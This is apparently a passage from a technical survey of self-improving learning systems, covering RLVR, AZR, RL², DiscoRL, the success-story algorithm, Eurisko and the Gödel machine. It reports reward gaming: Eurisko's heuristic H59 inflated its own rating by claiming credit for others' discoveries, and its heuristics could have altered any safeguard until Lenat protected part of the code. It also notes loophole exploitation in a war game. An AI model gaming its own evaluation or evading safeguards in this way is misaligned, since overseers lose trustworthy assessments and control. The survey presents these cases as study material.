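Evidence from inside the models is mixed. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights change almost linearly during training, and takes this as a sign that RLVR mainly amplifies reasoning the model already had. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning appears only during training. Neither measurement directly tests which problems a model can solve.

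The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a long solution fails if any of its steps fails, so small improvements to familiar steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. These results show that RLVR can extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts. How much further repeated rounds can extend it is still unknown.

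### Why better coding gives AZR no control over its training

AZR gets better at writing programs, and a program controls its training, but nothing in the design connects the two. The executor uses each program the proposer writes as an exercise. It runs the program on an input and stores the output. If the model happened to write a better version of AZR's own learning algorithm, the executor would do the same with it, and the old algorithm would go on updating the weights. The ban on certain system packages also blocks some, but not all, of the ways a practice program could interfere with the computer it runs on.

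A model with these skills could edit training code if someone gave it access to the files and a way to deploy its changes, as designers of self-editing coding agents do. Zhao and colleagues suggest a smaller step for future work, in which the model would learn to define how proposals become tasks, a procedure that people wrote for AZR.

During training, a fixed algorithm therefore makes lasting changes to the weights and the store of tasks. The reward formulas, the three task types, the prompts and the executor's checks also stay as the researchers wrote them. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify early programs with fixed learning algorithms as advanced learning systems rather than fully self-referential ones. AZR has the same limitation, even though it trains on coding tasks.

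The executor is a strong evaluator of answers, near the top of the ranking by Chen and colleagues, but it cannot measure whether a task is worth learning from. AZR uses the solver's success rate for that, which is the same kind of signal that the proposer in the Lean experiment learned to exploit.

Whether one improvement helps with the next depends largely on the proposer, and AZR gives only weak evidence that training the proposer matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solving role of the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full system. In the Lean experiment, Bailey and colleagues ran a test closer to the frozen-copy comparison that Dong and colleagues ask for. They froze the proposer, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could produce. The system solved fewer of the target problems than it did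 with a proposer that kept learning. Training the proposer had therefore improved one part of the process that produces later improvements. The Guide stayed frozen throughout, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems.

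## Reinforcement learners whose learning rule also changes

AlphaGo Zero and AZR learn by rules that people wrote and that training doesn't change. In other systems, training can also change the learning rule. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and its usual sign is that a system learns each new task faster, on average, than it learned earlier ones.

Most meta-learning has an inner loop that learns a task and an outer loop that adjusts how the inner loop learns. In RL² and DiscoRL, people wrote the outer loop, and it stays fixed. The older success-story algorithm has no separate outer learner. The agent's actions include instructions that edit its policy, and these edits can change how often it uses those same instructions.

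### RL²: a network whose activity does the learning

In November 2016 two groups published much the same idea. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a running memory, its hidden state, and updates it at every step:

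h_t = f_W(h_{t−1}, x_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Here h is the hidden state, W is the weights, x is the agent's observation, and a and r are its previous action and the reward that followed. The network chooses its next action from h_t. Because the reward is one of the inputs, the network can act differently after a win than after a loss even if W never changes.

The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with unknown payout rates. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent has 100 pulls, and each machine pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. The agent has to try both machines to find out which is better, but it earns less on average from each pull on the worse one. After 100 pulls the hidden state resets and the agent faces a new pair of machines with new payout rates. Over 20,000 such episodes, the outer algorithm slowly adjusts W to raise the total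 reward. W can store a method for finding the better machine, but storing which machine is better would not help, because that differs from episode to episode.

The researchers then set the outer learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new pairs. With its weights frozen, it still learned which machine to prefer. It lost less reward than two human-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are for the best five of 100 training settings. A network that did not receive the reward as an input played at chance level.

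The network learns a rule fitted to the tasks it practised on. Suppose two machines are linked so that one pays 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the agent pulls the left one and gets nothing. The chance that the left machine is the good one drops from 50 to 10 per cent. If the two payout rates are instead independent and every rate is equally likely, the same loss only lowers the left machine's expected rate from 1/2 to 1/3 and reveals nothing about the right one. An agent using a rule suited to the first case would therefore draw conclusions too quickly in the second. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on linked machines, which did about as well as the Gittins index on such machines but worse than other networks on independent ones.

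In another experiment the payout rates drifted, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network's choices matched those of a learner that gives recent results more weight when the rates change quickly. In effect, the network had acquired an adjustable learning rate, separate from the one in the outer algorithm.

The outer algorithm still limits how good the inner rule can become. With five machines and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index strategy. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned only 438.9, against 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed equally well, so the network was capable of a better learning rule than the outer algorithm had found.

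Even a perfect outer algorithm would eventually have nothing left to improve. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a fully trained RL² network mimics the best possible strategy for its range of tasks without further changes to its weights. The fast learning also doesn't directly improve how the network learns, because the hidden state, which holds everything the network has worked out about a task, resets before the next task, and only the outer algorithm can change the weights W.

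### DiscoRL: training the network that sets the targets

RL² stores its learned rule inside the agent. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL puts the rule in a separate network, which can then train new agents. The web page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies their article in *Nature*, calls this network the meta-network.

A learning rule has to determine what an agent's outputs should move towards. In AlphaGo Zero the targets were the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, because its designers chose them. In DiscoRL the meta-network produces the targets. The agent outputs a policy π and a set of further predictions y, to which nobody has assigned a meaning. The meta-network reads a short stretch of play backwards, including the rewards and the agent's outputs, so its targets for one moment can take account of what happened next. It then produces a target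 policy π̂ and target predictions ŷ. The agent's weights θ change to reduce this loss:

l = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + auxiliary terms

D measures the distance between an output and its target. The auxiliary terms train a few conventional predictions, such as the expected reward from each action.

This is the inner loop. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. The outer loop changes those weights, written η, according to the following gradient:

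∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)]

J is the reward an agent earns after its updates. The first factor describes how a small change to the rule would have altered the agent's weights, and the second describes how that change in weights would have affected its reward. E is an average over many agents.

In a toy case, an agent has one weight, θ, and a learning rule with one adjustable number, η. The objective is J = −(θ − 1)², so the best weight is 1. The rule is θ′ = θ + η·g, where g is the slope of J at the starting weight. An agent that starts at θ = 0 has g = 2, so if η is 0.1, it moves to 0.2 and J is −0.64. The slope of J is now 1.6, and θ′ increases by 2 per unit of η, so the gradient for the rule is 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. Because this gradient is positive, the outer loop should increase η. With an outer step size of 0.03, η rises to about 0.2, and the next agent to start from 0 reaches 0.39 in a single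 update, with J at −0.37. The outer loop has improved the rule, but its own step size remains 0.03.

DeepMind first ran this process on 57 Atari video games and called the resulting rule Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, gives its score as 13.86, an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). Disco57 outscored the published rules designed by people, including strong ones that plan ahead with a learned model of the game. The search used 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPU cores for 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly equivalent to three ordinary experiments on each.

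New agents trained with Disco57 also did well on games that had played no part in the rule's discovery. They beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from a set of 103 environments, which added ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison, and it reached human level on the survival game Crafter.

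The outer loop also shaped the unassigned predictions in ways its designers had not specified. Some rise sharply before large rewards, and some carry information about how uncertain the agent's policy will soon be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced an earlier system in 2020 that learned both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions, but from much simpler tasks. Oh and colleagues report that the newer rule gets stronger as the training environments, which people supply along with the computing time, become more numerous, varied and complex.

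People also designed the agent's architecture, the distance D, the auxiliary terms and the procedure for calculating the outer gradient. Each game's score determines what counts as better. When the search ends, the meta-network's weights are fixed as well. An agent that learns with Disco103 therefore follows a fixed rule, as AlphaGo Zero did, although an algorithm found Disco103.

### Tests of the discovered rule in 2026

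DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers could test it under different conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) also repeated the discovery process on a small scale. Random neural networks determined how each training game responded to actions and what it rewarded. Gaspard selected 16 games on which an ordinary algorithm could learn something and trained a new rule on them for about 225 million steps, roughly 1/150 as many as Disco57 needed.

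The table gives average scores on six human-designed tasks, where higher is better. Every agent started from scratch and trained for 4 million steps. "Untrained" is the new rule before any discovery, and DQN is a well-known algorithm that people designed more than a decade ago.

| Task | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
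| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The new rule beat its untrained version on all six tasks and all 20 random games, so training on artificial games can improve a learning rule. But DQN beat the new rule on every task in the table and beat Disco103 on four. These tests used short training and small networks that read the game's memory instead of its screen, whereas DeepMind's agents had large networks and up to 200 million steps. The results show that a rule discovered under one set of conditions can lose to a much older rule under different conditions, but given these differences, they don't overturn the Atari record.

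Partners that are also learning cause further trouble. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents in teams. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the visible progress had come from the partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a method people designed for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, it also coped better with unfamiliar partners, scoring 9.96 on average against 2.99.

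Luo and Li then trained the rule further on cooperative tasks. The revised rule later brought a gain of 0.21 if the partner had learned from its own separate experience during this stage, but a loss of 0.36 if the partner had learned from the experience it shared with the agent. More time in the outer loop therefore does not reliably produce a better rule.

### The success-story algorithm: an agent that edits its own policy

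Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that meta-learning spares people from designing a learning algorithm, but they then have to design the algorithm that learns it. Adding another learner on top only moves the problem up a level, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that this leads to an infinite regress. One way to avoid the regress is to use a single level that can modify itself.

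Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering built such an agent in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). Its policy is a table that gives the probability of executing each instruction at each point in a short program. Most instructions are simple operations, such as adding two numbers in memory, but one, IncProb, raises a chosen probability in the table by 15 per cent and scales down the alternatives. The table also contains IncProb's own probabilities, so the agent can become more or less likely to modify itself and can come to target particular parts of the table.

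Most such edits will be useless or harmful, especially at first, when the agent executes instructions at random. The success-story algorithm decides which to keep. It saves the old probabilities before each edit, and at certain checkpoints it undoes recent edits until the remaining ones satisfy this condition:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V)

R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t. The times t₁ to t_V, from earliest to latest, are the checkpoints after which the surviving edits began. Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time since one of those checkpoints. The average since each surviving group of edits began must therefore be higher than the average since the previous surviving checkpoint. The clock never resets, and the time the agent spends modifying itself counts too.

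Suppose the agent has earned 10 by time 100, when the first checkpoint occurs, and then makes edit A. By time 200 it has earned 30. Its average since A is 20/100 = 0.20, compared with 30/200 = 0.15 over its whole life, so A stays. The agent now makes edit B. By time 300 it has earned 40. Its average since B is 10/100 = 0.10, which is below its average since A of 30/200 = 0.15, so the algorithm undoes B. It then checks A again and keeps it, because 0.15 is still above the lifetime average of 40/300 = 0.133.

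If the agent had earned 60 by time 300 instead, the three averages would be 0.20 over its life, 0.25 since A and 0.30 since B, and both edits would survive. A's average would have risen from 0.20 to 0.25 because of reward that came after B. In this way an early edit gets credit for later edits that it made possible, which is the effect that recursive self-improvement requires. But A would get the same credit if it had nothing to do with B, or if the task had simply become easier. The agent lives only once, so the algorithm cannot compare it with a copy that never made the edit. (Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine demands a proof instead of a track record.)

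### What the self-editing agents achieved

In the main test of IncProb, the agent had to compute a series of increasingly difficult functions, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. The researchers moved on to harder functions as its reward improved. After about 100 million attempts, it could compute the last one almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts, a billion times as many. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and much of the difference may come from the gradual sequence of tasks, since the easier functions are steps towards the harder ones.

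The agent soon used IncProb to modify itself far more often than at the start, then did so much less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. Of about 500,000 self-modifications, only some 200 survived. The change in frequency is suggestive, but Schmidhuber and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how far the agent was using self-modification to get better at self-modification. A comparison with an agent that modified itself at a fixed rate would have helped to answer this.

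A separate experiment tested the criterion without self-editing. A fixed search procedure looked for programs that could reach up to seven goals in a maze, and a fixed rule made the instructions in successful programs more likely in later searches. This procedure took 1.82 million steps over a whole series of tasks, but 873,000 when the success-story algorithm undid changes that no longer seemed to help. With the algorithm, 63 changes remained at the end, compared with 996 without it. The algorithm also let the search discard changes that suited an earlier goal too closely. The criterion is therefore useful even when the system cannot edit its own learning.

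The self-editing method also worked on a harder task, in which two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once in 300,000 steps. After 130,000 attempts, the average attempt was 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method, had failed on this task. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, each both predator and prey. Their stores of surviving edits tended to keep growing as they found better ways to pursue and escape.

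### Whether the improvement compounds

The five questions have different answers for each design.

| | RL² | DiscoRL | Success-story algorithm with IncProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights, which hold the fast learning rule, and the hidden state, which lasts for one task | The agents' weights and, during discovery, the meta-network's weights | The policy, including its tendency to modify itself |
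| What makes the change? | The outer algorithm changes the weights, and the network updates its hidden state | The meta-network guides changes to agents, and the outer gradient changes the meta-network | The agent's own instructions; the success-story algorithm undoes some of them |
| What stays fixed? | The outer algorithm, the architecture and the range of tasks | The outer procedure, the architectures, the form of the loss and the environments | The instruction set, the size of each edit and the success criterion |
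| What judges the result? | Total reward over a whole task | The reward that agents earn after learning | Reward per unit of time over the agent's life |
| Does a change improve later changes? | It speeds up learning within a task, but not the outer algorithm | A better rule trains better agents, but does not update itself | It can, but the experiments do not isolate the effect |

For RL² and DiscoRL, the answer to the fifth question depends on whether it refers to changes to the agents or to the learning rule. Gaspard's comparison of the trained rule with its untrained version resembles the frozen-copy test that Dong and colleagues call for. The trained rule passed, so discovery had improved the process that improves agents. But the same outer procedure would have made the next change to the rule whether or not the rule had been trained. A better rule may help that procedure a little, because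 more capable agents reach new situations and give it more useful data, much as a stronger AlphaGo Zero produced better games. Neither design lets the learned rule replace the procedure that trained it, so the recursion stops after one level.

Yampolskiy draws the same distinction, classing meta-learning as non-recursive but the success-story algorithm as recursive self-improvement. This seems right in terms of what the system can change, because the same instructions that improve the agent's performance can also alter how it later improves itself, with no fixed number of levels.

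The evidence on growth is much weaker. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee ever-increasing reward in general environments, and that nothing useful can be said about the speed of improvement. On the function task, self-modification declined once the agent had mastered the last function. Improvement seems to have lasted longest in the chase, where each agent faced opponents that were also improving. Self-play provides the same pressure without self-editing, so the chase does not show that self-editing sustained the improvement.

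More recent systems edit program code instead of a table of probabilities. In Yu, Gong and colleagues' *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), one language-model agent rewrites the source code of a learned optimisation method, including the code that trains it. A second agent edits the first agent's instructions and its own. The system can therefore change parts of the training procedure that DiscoRL's outer loop leaves fixed. The weights of the underlying language model and the method for scoring each new version do not change.

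## Eurisko: a program that edited its own heuristics

Programs that edit their own methods are much older than language models. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and described its main results in 1983. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for new concepts and designs in fields ranging from set theory to chip design, and it could also create, rate and change those heuristics. The forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) quotes Yudkowsky's view that it may have been the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

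Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for elementary mathematics. AM started from the basic ideas of set theory and, using 243 heuristics, reached prime numbers and a form of Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes. It then moved into fields where it had no good heuristics and could not find new heuristics. Lenat planned for Eurisko to treat heuristics as one more field to explore.

### Heuristics stored as concepts

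Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program in which every concept is a unit, a record of named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game has slots for the categories it belongs to, its chance of hitting a target, and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit. Its If slots contain tests for when to apply it, its Then slots contain actions, and other slots record how it has performed.

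Eurisko's heuristics have the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic that modifies concepts can also modify heuristics. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. Eurisko later defined such a class and kept it because running a heuristic on other heuristics usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Testing a new heuristic could require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

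The program works in three nested loops. It picks a topic, such as number theory, then the most highly rated task on that topic's agenda, and then the heuristics to apply to the task. Heuristics can put new tasks on the agenda, including tasks to change a heuristic. Lenat gives this example, which starts with a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had a long record of use. Another heuristic recommends trying to generalise any operator that has often succeeded, and since heuristics count as operators, it added a task to generalise H12.
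2. When that task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test for relevance joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. It made a copy, H12′, with OR instead, so that any one of them was enough.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 but turned out to be truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it.
4. The program then wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any If slot, one prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and one prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.
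5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and kept detailed records. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about the quick test.

The permanent rules affect how Eurisko later changes its heuristics, so this episode meets Niu and colleagues' definition of recursion. The rules save time by excluding one kind of useless edit, but Lenat reports no comparison with a copy of the program that lacked them, so it is unclear how much they helped.

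### The Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than 100 pages of rules set out the costs and constraints. Tactics matter little once the fighting starts, so the better-designed fleet usually wins. The number of possible fleets is enormous because each ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can include up to 100 different ships.

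Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most human entrants brought. Eurisko altered the fleet, at first at random, and simulated battles between versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several possible design rules that would have favoured the winner. If it could not choose between these rules from past battles, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. The surviving rules then guided further alterations.

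This was a kind of self-play, except that the program recorded what it learned as readable rules instead of changed weights. It spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it can have fought at most 39,000 battles, far fewer than the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played.

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 of 20 ships and Eurisko with 81. After four exchanges, the opponent had 1 ship and Eurisko had 46, and a fifth exchange finished the battle. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found its value by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a hopeless fleet in a simulation. The fleet won all six rounds of the tournament, although several opponents resigned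 early, including two who never fired a shot.

Lenat acknowledges that the program had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. These discoveries helped win the game but had little to do with real ships. The game's rules were the evaluator, and the search exploited them much as the first adversary exploited Go scoring against KataGo.

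The organisers then changed the rules, for example by prohibiting repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. This was only a week before the 1982 tournament, according to a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One heuristic recommended designs that were nearly extreme. Eurisko used it to quickly design an almost defenceless ship that had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before, and the fleet won again. The organisers told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered a third time, and he agreed not to.

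The second win is some evidence that what Eurisko had learned was useful beyond the exact task it learned it on. But after every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. The program had come up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. But Lenat's contribution was largely in deciding which heuristics to keep, which a self-improving program would have to do well without help. The tournaments therefore can't show how far Eurisko would have got on its own.

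### Credit without useful work, and edits that broke the program

A simulated battle showed clearly how good a fleet was, but no comparable test existed for a heuristic. Eurisko judged heuristics by their Worth, which the heuristics themselves could influence. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first could not see what made it so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

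This kind of cheating proved hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard. To keep the ratings meaningful, Lenat eventually had to limit Eurisko's power to rewrite itself by setting aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Eurisko also created a heuristic that recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written. By luck, Eurisko deleted that one among the first, which ended the problem.

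Eurisko was less successful at editing its central machinery. Lenat had represented the three loops as units so that the program could improve its own control code, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

Eurisko did slightly better with small substitutions. The programming language Lisp has two tests of equality. EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL checks whether their contents match. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried swapping them in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few improved the code. Eurisko also found that running EQ before EQUAL saved time, which exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp.

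### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat applied Eurisko to eight kinds of task but names only two, fleet design and three-dimensional computer chips, in which it found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports novel designs and design rules from three chip experiments. One simple device computed two logical functions at once. In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

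In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown trace much of the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program for recognising examples of it. The program for "set of sets", for instance, checks that an object is a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a program that recognises lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to short programs often gave meaningful results. They argue that AM's success therefore depended on Lisp as well as its heuristics, and that this success faded as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

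Heuristics were not so closely related to Lisp. In early versions of Eurisko, each had a large block of code for its If part and another for its Then part, some more than a page long. Changing a word in such a block nearly always produced a useless rule. Lenat therefore divided the blocks among many specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics again.

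The remedy had to continue as the program explored new areas, because each area needed its own slots. Eurisko could create some of them. When the Parts slot for chip designs filled with dozens or even hundreds of entries, Eurisko split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. But it rarely did this, and people had devised many of the slots that made heuristics editable in the first place. In a passage that *Doug Lenat* (2023) reproduces from an earlier version of the paper, Lenat and Brown call finding a suitable representation "just as serious a contributor to the bottleneck" as the interface between people and programs.

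In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase of MIT, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, proposed a related condition. He argued that a discovery program stalls unless its methods for forming concepts can also work on the concepts they produce. One of AM's methods turned lists of equal length into a standard form that Lenat named "numbers". This was a large step, but the method could recognise only a few built-in patterns in lists, and its output had none of them, so AM used the method only once.

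By the end of the decade, Lenat was putting more weight on a lack of knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), he asks why learning programs do not "just keep on going and become generally intelligent". He answers that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, and that Eurisko knew only about 10,000 things, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. By then he had begun Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common knowledge, and expected it to learn mostly by itself from about 1994. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum also propose that intelligent behaviour needs no undiscovered control structure. If they were right, better edits to Eurisko's three loops would not have removed its main limitation.

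These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each one accounts for. Lenat concedes that his account of which fields suit Eurisko is circular, since he drew it from the same successes and failures that it explains. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its results. Eurisko also ran on computers that were very slow by today's standards. Still, its heuristics had access to nearly all of its code, and they found little of value in most of the fields it tried. Access to one's own code is therefore not enough for open-ended improvement. A more competent programmer with the same access might have gone further, but we cannot tell from Eurisko how much further.

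### The source code and attempts to reproduce the results

Lenat did not publish Eurisko's source code, and later said that he had kept no copy. The 2009 forum post complained that nobody had ever confirmed his results and called for volunteers to rebuild the program. One reader could not work out the main loop from Lenat's detailed papers. Haase's earlier partial rebuild had shown that an attempt was possible, but his account of it does not include a repeat of the Traveller work.

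*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found the code in late 2023, after Lenat's death, by searching a public archive of Stanford's old computer files for filenames given in Lenat's thesis. The search led to Lenat's personal files, which had been password-protected during his lifetime and included AM, Eurisko and Traveller material. Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko running in a modern version of its original Lisp system with almost no changes.

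seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running the program but no results, and White_Flame does not report a repeat of the tournament wins either. Such a repeat may be hard to achieve. Lenat did the Traveller runs on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not match the version that won. Anyone repeating them would also have to replace his regular selection of heuristics, or leave it out, which would be more informative.

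### Where Eurisko stands on the five questions

Eurisko made lasting changes to its concepts, its heuristics and the slots that described them. Its heuristics made most of these changes, while Lenat deleted some, rewarded others and supplied the starting material for each field. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is indirect self-improvement because a person shared the work.

The protected code was fixed by design, and the control loops also stayed the same because edits to them failed. The basic operations for combining and altering concepts changed little, and Lenat thought new ones were unlikely ever to appear often.

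Simulated battles gave Eurisko a strong way to evaluate its fleets. To evaluate its heuristics, it had to rely on Lenat's opinion and on Worth, a form of self-assessment, which is at the weak end of Chen and colleagues' ranking. H59 is an early example of the weakness of self-assessment.

Some of Eurisko's changes did help with later ones. The general rules that carried over to the 1982 fleet are one example. Lenat also describes a simulation of biological evolution in which the program learned which features of an animal should change together. The animals hardly improved through random mutations, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. This comes close to the comparison that Dong and colleagues ask for, although Lenat gives no figures and these heuristics improved animals rather than other heuristics. For heuristics that improve other heuristics, he reports individual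 successes, such as the rule about AND and OR, but no measurement of whether good new heuristics came faster as they accumulated.

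## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

Eurisko could edit nearly all of its own code but had no reliable way to tell good edits from bad ones. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but the design shows more clearly than any working program what full self-rewriting would involve.

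### The program, its axioms and the switch

The machine is an ordinary computer with a lifetime of T steps. Its software, p, starts with two parts that share the computer's time. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learner. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to p, including to the searcher itself.

The searcher starts from axioms, statements that a proof may use without further justification. They describe:

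- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the costs of instructions and actions, and which inputs count as reward
- the environment, often as a set of probability distributions that might govern it
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability
- the exact contents of memory at the first step, including p
- the goal, in the form of a utility function u

It may seem circular for p to contain a full description of p, but a program can print its own code, so this is possible. The usual utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

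u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the state of the computer at time t, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E_μ is the expected value under the distribution μ that governs the environment. Time spent on proofs counts against expected reward, because the machine could have spent it earning reward.

The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate program, called switchprog, and a proof. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so an invalid step can never enter. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of this form, the target theorem:

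u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The time t₁ is slightly in the future to leave time for checking. The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0, and setting it to 1 transfers control to switchprog. The symbol ⊕ means that this bit has the given value and the rest of the state is unchanged. The left side is therefore the expected utility of running switchprog, and the right side is the expected utility of continuing with p. If the searcher proves the theorem in time, the machine sets the bit to 1 and runs switchprog, which can overwrite all of p.

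In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns reward by pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 steps remain, each press takes one step and earns 1, and switching to a program that only presses the lever takes 10 steps. Switching earns 990. If the machine carries on with its current program, it will need at least 100 steps to find another proof and won't press the lever in the meantime, so it can earn at most 900. To prove that switching is better, the machine needs only an upper limit on the utility of carrying on, not the exact value.

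### What "globally optimal" means

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds might settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to rule this out. The argument is short:

1. At t₁ the machine either runs switchprog or carries on with p.
2. Carrying on includes continuing the search, and so includes any other rewrite that the search would later find and make.
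3. The right side of the target theorem therefore already counts the value of those later rewrites.
4. If the left side is still greater, switching now is better than waiting to see what else the search finds.

The left side likewise includes everything that follows from the switch, including later rewrites by the new program. One proof therefore covers the whole chain of changes. This is how Schmidhuber answers the infinite regress in meta-learning, since the design needs no separate learner above the first to judge how well it learns.

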